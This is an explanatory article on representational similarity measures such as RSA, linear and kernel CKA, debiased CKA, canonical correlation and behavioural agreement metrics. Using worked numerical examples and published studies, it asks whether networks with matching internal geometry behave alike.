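# Representational similarity measures (RSA, CKA and others) and whether matching geometry implies matching behaviour

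## Activations, geometry and behaviour: what is being compared

Representational similarity measures give a numerical score for how similar the internal activity of two neural networks, or of a network and a brain, is when both respond to the same inputs. The two best known are representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists introduced in 2008, and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which machine-learning researchers proposed for neural networks in 2019. Both start from how a system arranges inputs relative to one another, meaning which pictures or sentences produce nearly the same pattern of activity and which produce very different ones. Researchers use the scores to ask whether two networks that started from different random weights ended up with similar internal activity, which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, or how closely an artificial network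 resembles a region of visual cortex.

Whether a high score means that the two systems do the same thing depends on what the score compares and on what "do the same thing" means. People use the phrase in at least four ways.

### One layer as a table of numbers

A simple network is a chain of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The activation matrix $X$ records the outputs of a layer's $p$ units for a fixed set of $n$ inputs, so it has $n$ rows and $p$ columns. Each row is the whole layer's response to one input, and each column is one unit's response across all the inputs. This matrix is the layer's representation of those inputs, and a different set of inputs would give a different matrix. For brain data, the columns are neurons or voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner can tell apart.

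The readout is everything after the chosen layer. If $h$ is the network up to and including that layer, and $g$ is the readout, then the output for an input $x$ is $g(h(x))$. The activation matrix records $h$ on the chosen inputs but contains nothing about $g$, which causes much of the difficulty in inferring behaviour from representations.

*Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes each row as a point in a space with one axis per unit, so inputs with similar responses lie close together. The representational geometry is the set of distances (or inner products) between those points. Suppose two networks, A and B, each have a layer of two units and respond to four pictures as follows.

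| Picture | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mug | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bowl | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| cat | 3 | 0 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| dog | 3 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

In network A, unit 1 separates the animals from the crockery, and unit 2 separates mug from bowl and cat from dog. Network B's points are A's points rotated by 45 degrees.

Principal components describe such a cloud of points without reference to the units. The first principal component is the direction along which the points vary most, after subtracting each column's mean. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. In A, the first component runs along unit 1 and accounts for 90% of the variance, and the second runs along unit 2 and accounts for 10%. B's two components account for the same shares but lie diagonally between its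 units. The squared distance between two points is the sum of their squared differences along all the components, so the components with the most variance mostly determine the distances.

Those large components tend to recur from one trained network to the next. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) compared the same intermediate layer of two networks that had the same architecture but started from different random weights. They coloured each test picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by its position on the first two components of one network, then plotted it on the first two components of the other. The colours stayed in order, so distances between inputs are also similar across such networks.

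A probe is a decoder, usually linear, that an experimenter trains to test what a representation encodes. A linear probe has a weight for each unit and an offset, which the experimenter fits on some rows of $X$ to predict a label. The experimenter then checks the predictions on other rows. The network's behaviour comes from its own readout, not from the probe, so a probe on A could learn to tell mugs from bowls even if A's readout never used unit 2.

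A probe can succeed on many different geometries. Kriegeskorte and Kievit sketched ten hypothetical arrangements of light and dark items, and in eight of them the two categories can be told apart. In one, the categories form separate clusters; in another, a straight line divides a single cluster into the two categories; in a third, all the items of a category sit at the same point. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2023), a linear decoder reveals a single projection of the geometry, while the full distance matrix captures the information available in any linear projection, provided the noise is equally strong in all directions.

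### Why units cannot be matched one by one

The numbering of hidden units is arbitrary, so unit 1 in one network need not correspond to unit 1 in another. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Searching for each unit's best match in the other network sometimes works, but it fails in the example, where A's unit 2 has an absolute correlation of only about 0.32 with either unit of B. B still carries the same distinction as A's unit 2, but spreads it over two units.

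There is some reason to expect this in real networks. Kornblith and colleagues point out that when the initial random weights have no preferred direction, as with the usual Gaussian initialisation, rotating the activations doesn't change the distribution of training trajectories. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, mentions exceptions such as word embeddings whose axes stand for scales like bright to dark. Treating rotated versions of these embeddings as equivalent would discard the meaning of the axes.

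The problem is worse when comparing models with brains. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to test computational models of vision against brain scans, but no one knows which unit of a model should correspond to which voxel. The same difficulty arises between two people, between a person and a monkey, and between two recording methods. Researchers can estimate a mapping, but Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that this generally requires a separate set of experimental data.

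The solution is to compare relations between inputs. In the example, all six distances are the same in A and B (mug to bowl is 1, mug to cat is 3, mug to dog about 3.16, and so on), although almost none of the individual activations match. Rotating or reflecting the activation space multiplies $X$ by a matrix $Q$ with $QQ^\top = I$. This leaves the table of inner products between rows, $XX^\top$, unchanged: $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. These inner products determine the distances, so the distances don't change either. The table is $n \times n$ however many units the layer has, so a layer of 64 units and a patch of cortex with thousands of voxels give tables of equal size.

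The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman applied this idea to mental representations in 1970. They argued that a representation need not resemble the thing it represents. The internal state for a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a flash of green light. They called this correspondence between the relations among objects and the relations among their representations a "second-order isomorphism", to distinguish it from a first-order isomorphism between each object and its own representation. In 2000 Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell applied much the same idea to artificial networks with different numbers of units, comparing them by the relative positions of their encodings.

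Kriegeskorte and colleagues turned the principle into a general method for neuroscience in 2008. RSA compares two systems by comparing their dissimilarity matrices, which are tables of the distances between each pair of inputs. The first demonstration related brain scans of people looking at objects to computational models of widely varying complexity. Kornblith and colleagues brought the approach to machine learning with CKA, which compares tables of inner products. They reported that CKA could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starts, which earlier indexes had failed to do. The linear form of CKA is equivalent to a coefficient that statisticians had used since 1976 and to another that the psychologist Ledyard Tucker published in 1951.

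### Four meanings of "the same behaviour"

Two classifiers may agree item by item, giving the same output for everything in a test set, or they may only have equal accuracy, the measure used on leaderboards. Decoding studies often look for equal decodable information, which means that an experimenter's decoder could extract the same facts from both systems, regardless of how either system uses them. Anyone who plans to replace one model with another usually cares about agreement on new inputs, including noisy, unusual or deliberately misleading ones.

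If two systems give the same answer to every item in a test set, they have equal accuracy on it. If they agree on every possible input, they also agree on every item in any test set. Beyond these cases, one kind of match guarantees very little about another.

Two classifiers that each label 180 of 200 pictures correctly may make their 20 errors on the same pictures or on entirely different ones. If the errors are on entirely different pictures, the classifiers disagree on 40 pictures, a fifth of the test, despite having identical accuracy.

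Matching decodable information is also neither necessary nor sufficient for matching output. For example, network A could have a readout that answers "yes" when unit 1 exceeds 1.5, while an exact copy of its layer has a readout that answers "yes" when unit 2 exceeds 0.5. The two activation matrices are identical, so every probe works equally well on both. Yet the answers agree only for the mug and the dog, two of the four pictures, which is the average agreement expected from coin flips. Conversely, a network that maps mug and bowl to one point and cat and dog to another can sort animals from crockery without error, as the first readout does, although no probe could recover from its activations which animal was shown.

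Two readouts that agree on every tested input can still disagree on a new one. A readout that outputs "yes" when unit 1 exceeds 1.5 and another that requires it to exceed 2.5 agree on all four pictures, but they disagree on a plush cat that drives unit 1 to 2. Klabunde and colleagues similarly note that high agreement on a real test set may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal differences.

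### Measuring how alike two sets of outputs are

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which two classifiers choose the same label:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{\hat y_i = \hat y'_i\}$$

Here $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y'_i$ are the two models' predicted labels for input $i$, and the indicator is 1 when they are equal and 0 otherwise. One minus the agreement is the disagreement, which engineers also call churn. Measuring it requires no correct labels and no access to either model's internals.

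Most classifiers produce a probability for each label before they choose one, and the agreement rate discards those probabilities. The Jensen–Shannon divergence keeps them. For one input with output distributions $P$ and $P'$ and average $M = (P+P')/2$, it is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P'\,\|\,M), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_c P_c \log\frac{P_c}{M_c},$$

and one averages over inputs. Zero means identical distributions. The two measures can rank pairs of models in opposite orders. If one model gives "cat" 51% against "dog" 49%, and another gives 49% against 51%, their labels conflict while the divergence is about 0.0002 (with natural logarithms). If the second model instead gives "cat" 99%, the labels agree and the divergence is about 0.19, nearly a thousand times larger.

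Both the agreement rate and accuracy leave a nuisance behind: two good classifiers agree often simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure they call error consistency. For each item it records only whether each classifier was right or wrong. If the classifiers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent, the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong should be

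$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

With $c_{\text{obs}}$ for the share actually observed, error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists had long used to compare human raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate would by chance both be right or both be wrong on $0.81 + 0.01 = 82\%$ of items. If they actually do so on 91% of items, then $\kappa = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5$, halfway between chance and perfect consistency. On 200 pictures, that means 11 shared errors, compared with 2 expected by chance. If they shared no errors, $\kappa$ would be about −0.11, the lowest value possible at these accuracies.

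Error consistency measures only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it counts two classifiers as consistent when one calls a bear a dog and the other calls it a chair. The version of kappa that Klabunde and colleagues describe compares the predicted labels and would count them as disagreeing. When accuracy is nearly perfect, there are too few errors to compare, and at 100% the error consistency formula becomes zero divided by zero.

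Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare people with image classifiers, including CORnet-S, a recurrent network that its developers had called the best current model of the primate ventral visual stream, the brain's pathway for recognising objects. CORnet-S led Brain-Score, a benchmark that includes how well a model's activations predict the firing of neurons. Each test picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these pictures, people were consistent with one another at $\kappa = 0.331$. CORnet-S was consistent with people at only 0.066, no better than a standard ResNet-50 (0.068) or the much older AlexNet (0.080), but it was consistent with ResNet-50 at 0.711. CORnet-S therefore did well on a benchmark built largely around internal activity, while its errors were hardly more human than those of its rivals. This result does not test RSA or CKA, because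 predicting neurons from activations is a different operation from comparing geometries.

The choice of test items can change these figures greatly. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained variants of one network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing the architecture, the optimiser, the random start or the order of the data. Error consistency stayed around 0.7 whatever they changed. They then tested eleven deliberately dissimilar models and found that 46.0% of the images were "trivial", meaning almost every model got them right, and 11.5% were "impossible", meaning almost every model got them wrong. When they removed both groups of images, error consistency fell close to zero for many pairs of models.

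The procedure itself causes some of that fall. With only two models, deleting every image on which both succeed or both fail would leave only disagreements. Meding and colleagues reply correctly that in a larger group any given pair could still agree on the remaining images, but the selection still lowers consistency. The safer interpretation is that much of the original 0.7 came from images that are easy or hard for all the models. Unusual inputs also don't always make models behave differently. In the 2020 experiments, networks tested on three kinds of altered picture still had consistencies of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.67 with one another.

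### The question in both directions

Two networks, $g_A \circ h_A$ and $g_B \circ h_B$, receive the same inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and produce activation matrices $X_A$ and $X_B$ at the chosen layers. A similarity score depends only on $X_A$ and $X_B$, while behaviour, in three of its four senses, also depends on the readouts $g_A$ and $g_B$.

Klabunde and colleagues hold that neither kind of similarity implies the other in general. They do infer that if two models' outputs differ substantially, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. The identical layers with two different readouts fall under that exception. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate why identical output cannot show that two systems work alike inside with Quicksort and Mergesort, which always return the same sorted list but use different steps. These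 claims are about what is possible, and don't establish how often trained networks have one kind of similarity without the other, or whether extra conditions would rule that out.

The question has two parts. The first is how far two networks must agree when the distances between the rows of $X_A$ equal those between the rows of $X_B$, or are close to equal according to a similarity score. The networks could agree in their outputs on $x_1, \dots, x_n$, in their accuracy, in what a decoder can extract, or in their outputs on other inputs. The second part is whether the distances must also agree when the networks agree in one of these senses.

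## How RSA and CKA are computed

RSA and linear CKA both turn each of two activation matrices, $X$ and $Y$, into an $n \times n$ table, usually of distances for RSA and of inner products for CKA. They then score how well the two tables match, using slightly different formulas.

In the following example, three units respond to four inputs.

| Input | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
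| 2 | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −10 | −1 | 1 |

Network X has units a and b, and network Y has units a and c. Each unit's activations have mean zero across the inputs, and the three units are uncorrelated. Unit a carries 99% of the variance in both networks and separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4. The remaining 1% comes from b in network X, which groups input 1 with input 3, and from c in network Y, which groups input 1 with input 4.

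### RSA

The first step is to compute the distance between every pair of rows. With Euclidean distance, inputs 1 and 2 are 2 apart in network X because they differ only on unit b. Inputs 1 and 3 differ only on unit a and are 20 apart. Inputs 1 and 4 differ on both units, so their distance is $\sqrt{20^2 + 2^2} \approx 20.10$.

| Pair | Distance in X | Distance in Y | Rank in X | Rank in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
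| 1–2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1–3 | 20 | 20.10 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 1–4 | 20.10 | 20 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 2–3 | 20.10 | 20 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 2–4 | 20 | 20.10 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A dissimilarity matrix is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, so the $n(n-1)/2$ entries above the diagonal contain all its information. The second step is to list these entries for each network and correlate the two lists. The Pearson correlation of the distances is 0.99995, but the Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, is only 0.5.

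In both networks, pairs 1–2 and 3–4 are close and the other four pairs are far apart. The networks differ in which of the far pairs are slightly farther. That difference is only 0.1, compared with a gap of 18 between near and far pairs, so it has little effect on the Pearson correlation. Spearman correlation uses ranks, which make the step from 2 to 20 the same size as the step from 20 to 20.10. Multiplying unit a by a thousand would bring the Pearson score even closer to 1 but leave the Spearman score at 0.5.

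Spearman and Pearson are both valid choices. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, recommend Spearman when a model predicts only the order of the distances, and Pearson when it also predicts the relative sizes of the gaps between them. For models that predict ties, they recommend Kendall's $\tau_A$, another rank correlation, which is 0.27 here. The original RSA proposal used Spearman, according to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021).

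The choice between Pearson and Spearman often matters much less on real data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brain responses to scenes across people, region by region. Replacing Pearson with Spearman produced nearly the same map, with a correlation of 0.99 between the regional scores. The earlier example is unusual because its distances form two tight groups with a wide gap between them. Networks that sort inputs into a few well-separated clusters come closest to this pattern.

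The choice of distance can also change the result. Euclidean distance depends on how strongly the units respond, whereas correlation distance, which is one minus the Pearson correlation between two rows, ignores each row's mean and scale. With only two units, any two rows of the example correlate at +1 or −1, so both networks have the same list of correlation distances (0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0), and the Spearman score rises from 0.5 to 1. The effect is rarely this extreme in a layer with hundreds of units. But correlation distance still subtracts each row's mean across units, and rotating the activation space changes that mean, so RSA with correlation distance is not strictly invariant to rotation.

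Brain recordings also contain measurement noise, which makes even identical responses look different. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that a squared distance computed from the average of $M$ repetitions is too large, on average, by the noise variance of the difference divided by $M$. If this excess is the same for every pair, correlating the squared distances removes it. It varies across pairs when some inputs have fewer usable trials, or when a fixed presentation order makes the noise in neighbouring trials similar. The solution is to use products of independent measurements. If $\delta_m$ is the difference between two inputs' responses in run $m$, and $p$ is the number of channels, the cross-validated squared distance is

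$$\tilde d = \frac{1}{M(M-1)\,p}\sum_{m}\sum_{m' \neq m} \delta_m \delta_{m'}^\top .$$

The expected value of a cross-validated distance is the true squared distance, because noise from separate runs averages out. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated pure noise for four conditions, with a correlation of 0.15 between neighbouring conditions, and tested which of two category models fitted better. With Pearson RSA on ordinary distances, the same model fitted better in 76.8% of simulated datasets. With cross-validated distances compared by their cosine, each model fitted better half the time, as it should on pure noise. The disadvantage of cross-validation is greater variance, which matters most when there are only two or three runs.

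### Linear CKA

CKA begins by subtracting each column's mean, so that every unit averages zero over the inputs. It then forms the two Gram matrices, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. To compare them it uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians introduced in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac1n \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

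The matrix $H$ does the centring, so it changes nothing if the columns already have mean zero. The trace multiplies each entry of one centred table by the matching entry of the other and adds up the products. HSIC grows when either network's activations grow, so CKA corrects for each network's HSIC with itself. With $h_{KL}$ as shorthand for the HSIC of $K$ and $L$, and $h_{KK}$ and $h_{LL}$ for that of each table with itself,

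$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{h_{KL}}{\sqrt{h_{KK}\,h_{LL}}} .$$

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, treated as lists of numbers, and lies between 0 and 1. The normalisation is important in practice. When Kornblith and colleagues matched layers across ten networks, they identified the right layer 22.2% of the time with linear HSIC, which is unnormalised, and 99.3% of the time with linear CKA.

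For centred matrices there is an equivalent formula that uses the units directly:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one network and every unit of the other, apart from a constant factor that cancels. This form is also cheaper to compute when there are many more inputs than units.

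For the example, the first row of $K$ is (101, 99, −99, −101) and the first row of $L$ is (101, 99, −101, −99). Multiplying matching entries over the whole tables gives 160,000, and the sum of squares is 160,016 for each. The unit form produces the same numbers from much smaller matrices:

$$X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 400 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top X = Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 400 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{400^2}{400^2 + 4^2} = 0.9999 .$$

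A third formula, also from Kornblith and colleagues, explains why the score is so high. Let $\lambda_X^i$ be the eigenvalues of $K$, which are proportional to the variances of network X's principal components, and let $u_X^i$ be the corresponding eigenvectors, which hold the inputs' normalised positions along those components. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \,\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}} .$$

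The score weights each match between components by the product of their variances. Unit a has 100 times the variance of b or c, so a match on a counts 10,000 times as much as a match between b and c would. Replacing c with an exact copy of b would raise the score only from 0.9999 to 1. The mean squared canonical correlation, which weights all directions equally, is 0.5 for the same pair of networks. If one network's readout used the sign of b and the other's used the sign of c, the two readouts would agree only on inputs 1 and 2.

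### The kernel version

The inner product is one way to measure how similar two rows are, and CKA accepts any positive definite kernel in its place. The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical rows and falls towards 0 as they move apart. One fills $K$ and $L$ with these values and applies the same HSIC and CKA formulas. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the distance beyond which pairs simply count as far apart, so a small $\sigma$ makes the score depend on close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues set it to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, which keeps the score unchanged when all activations grow by the same factor.

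In their layer-matching test, accuracy was 80.6% with $\sigma$ at 0.2 of the median distance, 99.1% at 0.4 and 99.3% at 0.8. The linear kernel did equally well and has no bandwidth to choose, and it became the standard. In the four-input example, an RBF kernel at 0.4 of the median gives a CKA of 0.999998, higher than linear CKA. The networks differ only on pairs that are far apart, and at that bandwidth the kernel values for 20 and 20.10 are both about 0.04.

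### How the two are related

*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that linear CKA, which compares inner products, equals RSA on squared Euclidean distances if one centres both dissimilarity matrices and compares them by their cosine. A squared distance can be written in terms of inner products as $D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$. The first term is constant along each row of the matrix and the second along each column, so centring removes both and leaves $HDH = -2HKH$. The factor of −2 is the same for both networks and cancels in the cosine. A similar result holds for the RBF kernel, where the equivalent RSA uses distances that level off beyond a certain size.

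Ordinary RSA omits that centring, which can change the result substantially. For example, suppose one single-unit network responds to three inputs with (1, −1, 0) and another with (1, 1, −2). The responses are uncorrelated, so linear CKA is 0. The squared distances are (4, 1, 1) and (0, 9, 9), and their uncentred cosine similarity is 1/3. Williams notes that this score cannot fall below 1/3 for any arrangement of three points in a plane. Pearson RSA on the same distances is −1, because it subtracts a single average from each list, whereas CKA's centring adjusts every row and column separately.

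Diedrichsen and colleagues found the same connection while addressing a statistical problem. Correlating two lists of distances treats the distances as independent measurements, but the distances from input 1 to input 2 and from input 1 to input 3 share the noise in input 1. With equal, independent noise and no true differences, their errors correlate at 0.25. Weighting the distances to undo these correlations and then taking the cosine gives exactly linear CKA. The same procedure with cross-validated distances gives an unbiased counterpart called the whitened unbiased cosine. In simulations based on three brain-imaging experiments, RSA with this weighting identified the correct model more often than unweighted RSA, and sometimes nearly as often as the theoretical optimum.

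A CKA of 0.8 and a Pearson RSA of 0.8 therefore don't indicate the same degree of similarity. Diedrichsen and colleagues point out that the whitened cosine is zero only if the model assigns zero distance to every pair of inputs with a nonzero distance in the data, so most models score well above zero and often close to 1. They suggest comparing each score with that of a null model in which all inputs are equally far apart. CKA and Pearson RSA can still rank brain regions similarly. In the scene study, their regional scores correlated at 0.91, although CKA gave higher scores to a region of lateral occipitotemporal cortex and lower ones to early visual areas.

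### When there are few inputs

The chosen inputs are usually a sample from a larger domain, which the calculations so far have ignored. The ordinary CKA formula overestimates similarity when the sample has few inputs relative to the number of units. The bias comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which holds each input's inner product with itself. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so two unrelated wide layers produce similar Gram matrices, with large entries on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere.

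Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation for matrices of independent random numbers with $p_1$ and $p_2$ columns:

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1 + \frac{n+1}{p_1}\right)\left(1 + \frac{n+1}{p_2}\right)}} .$$

They compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 units with others that had between 10 and 250,000 units. The approximate CKA rises with the number of units, from about 0.07 to 0.71, and would approach 1 if both matrices had many more units than inputs. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) raises the same concern about tools that use CKA to detect whether one language model derives from another. One of these tools uses only 200 inputs, which would give a CKA of about 0.95 for two unrelated random layers of 4,096 units.

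The standard correction uses an unbiased estimator of HSIC by Song and colleagues. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the uncentred Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero. Then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top \tilde K \mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top \tilde L \mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top \tilde K \tilde L \mathbf 1\right].$$

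The last two terms do the centring without using any input twice. Putting $\mathrm{HSIC}_u$ in all three places in the CKA formula gives debiased CKA, which needs at least four inputs and can be negative. Debiased CKA stayed near zero at every width in the random-matrix test by Murphy and colleagues. The four-input example still scores 0.99985, because debiasing corrects for sampling but not for the heavy weighting of large components.

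Murphy and colleagues then compared two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain scans of three people who had seen pictures of 720 kinds of object. As a control, they shuffled the scans so that each picture's activations were paired with the brain response to another picture. Shuffling hardly lowered ordinary CKA. Debiased CKA was close to zero for the shuffled scans and positive, though small, for correctly paired scans of early visual areas. Only the debiased scores reproduced the familiar pattern in which early visual areas best match a classifier's early layers and later areas best match its later layers. For magnetic recordings of brain activity, ordinary CKA was as high with shuffled data as with correctly paired data, and debiased CKA showed no similarity.

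They suggest that ordinary CKA partly detects a general structure common to neural data, since shuffled scans and random numbers gave different scores. There is a simpler explanation. The participation ratio of a representation is

$$\gamma = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

which equals $k$ when $k$ components have equal variance and the rest have none. Averaged over all possible shufflings, ordinary CKA is exactly $\sqrt{\gamma_X \gamma_Y}/(n-1)$, with both ratios computed from the centred Gram matrices of the sample. The baseline therefore depends only on how many directions each system uses. Independent random numbers spread over more directions than real voxels, which are correlated with one another, so they give a higher baseline.

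### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Shuffling can also serve as a correction, and it works for measures that have no debiased formula. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, recompute the score 200 times with the rows of one matrix in random order. They take roughly the 95th percentile of these scores as a threshold $\tau$, and rescale the observed score $s$ to

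$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right),$$

so that chance-level similarity becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1. If a study reports the best match over many pairs of layers, they repeat that search within every shuffle. Deeper networks offer more pairs to search and so have higher maxima by luck alone.

Calibration weakened the CKA evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even between vision and language models. Gröger and colleagues tested 204 vision–language pairs on 1,024 captioned images, using layers whose number of units ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for a measure based on which inputs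 are nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85, so some convergence remains, but much of the apparent trend in CKA came from larger models having wider and more numerous layers.

The threshold is reliable only if the inputs are shuffled appropriately. If they come in groups, such as frames from the same video, the permutations have to preserve the groups, because free shuffling breaks up relations that would exist anyway. Very small samples also limit what a test can show. In the four-input example, 8 of the 24 possible orderings keep the large split intact and score at least 0.9999, so even a nearly perfect CKA is not statistically significant by this test.

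### When there are few recorded neurons

An electrode array records a small fraction of the neurons in a brain area, and this causes an error in the opposite direction. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is too low when the recorded neurons are few compared with the dimensions of the full population's activity. Its denominator compares each population with itself, so every recorded neuron meets itself there and inflates the result. The numerator compares different neurons and has no such excess. If $q_X$ and $q_Y$ are the numbers of recorded neurons, and $\gamma_X$ and $\gamma_Y$ are now the participation ratios of the full populations, then approximately

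$$\mathbb{E}[\text{debiased CKA}] \approx \frac{\text{true CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1 + \frac{\gamma_X - 1}{q_X}\right)\left(1 + \frac{\gamma_Y - 1}{q_Y}\right)}} .$$

For two perfectly aligned populations with 300 equally strong dimensions and 200 recorded neurons each, the expected score is about 0.40 instead of 1. Adding more inputs does not help. Murphy and colleagues presented debiasing as a solution to CKA's sensitivity to the number of units, but Chun and colleagues reply that it works only when the true similarity is zero, as with random matrices.

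Their own estimator excludes products of a neuron with itself as well as products of an input with itself. They tested it on recordings from two monkeys viewing natural images. Each monkey had about 1,000 electrodes across V1, V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT), visual areas listed here in order of processing. They split one area's electrodes into two separate sets, between which the true CKA should be 1 on average. The new estimator came close to 1 with few electrodes, while ordinary and debiased CKA were well below 1 and varied with the number of electrodes.

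Between the two animals, the corrected CKA was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. A classifier's late layers also match IT less closely than its early layers match V1, by a similar factor, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier is a poorer model of IT. When an experimenter can record every unit in an artificial layer, that layer needs only the correction for inputs, because there are no unrecorded units to account for.

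Even the doubly corrected CKA is still biased, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. Chun and colleagues found that the remaining bias was much smaller than the bias they had removed. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves that CKA has no unbiased estimator and proposes a distance instead. The distance adds and subtracts three HSIC terms without dividing, so unbiased estimates of the terms give an unbiased total. The paper uses Song and colleagues' correction for the term that compares the two systems, and Chun and colleagues' correction for the two terms that compare each system with itself.

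## Other measures, and what each one ignores

An invariance is a change to the activations that never changes a measure's score. Linear CKA gives the same score if you reorder the units, rotate or reflect the activation space, or multiply every activation by the same positive number. Other measures have more or fewer invariances, so one measure can score a pair of networks as similar when another does not.

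The four-input example shows how far the measures can disagree. Networks X and Y share the dominant unit a and differ only in their small second units (b in X, c in Y), so their linear CKA was 0.9999.

### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for the next best pair, and so on:

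$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\, Yv_i),$$

where each new sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from the same network. There are as many canonical correlations as the smaller layer has units (if no unit is redundant), and researchers usually average them or their squares. In the example, the first pair is a with a, which gives 1. Only b and c remain, which gives 0, so the mean is 0.5.

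Unit b counts as much as unit a here because correlation doesn't depend on the size of the activations. More generally, replacing $X$ by $XA$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix, leaves every canonical correlation unchanged. Such a map can stretch and shear the activation space as well as rotate it. Kornblith and colleagues attribute to *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) the argument for ignoring these changes, which is that the next layer could undo them. If that layer computes $\sigma(XW + \beta)$, then giving it $XA$ and changing its weights to $A^{-1}W$ produces the same output.

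Raghu and colleagues proposed SVCCA, a variant of CCA that first discards the smallest principal components, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA to the rest. They regarded many low-variance directions as noise. In one 512-unit layer of an image classifier, 25 directions chosen by SVCCA were enough for nearly full accuracy without retraining. This is good evidence that a few directions can suffice, but weaker evidence that low variance means noise, because SVCCA also selects directions for their agreement between two networks. In the four-input example, unit a carries 99.01% of the variance, so the 99% rule discards b and c and gives a score of 1, whereas a 99.1% threshold would keep them and give 0.5.

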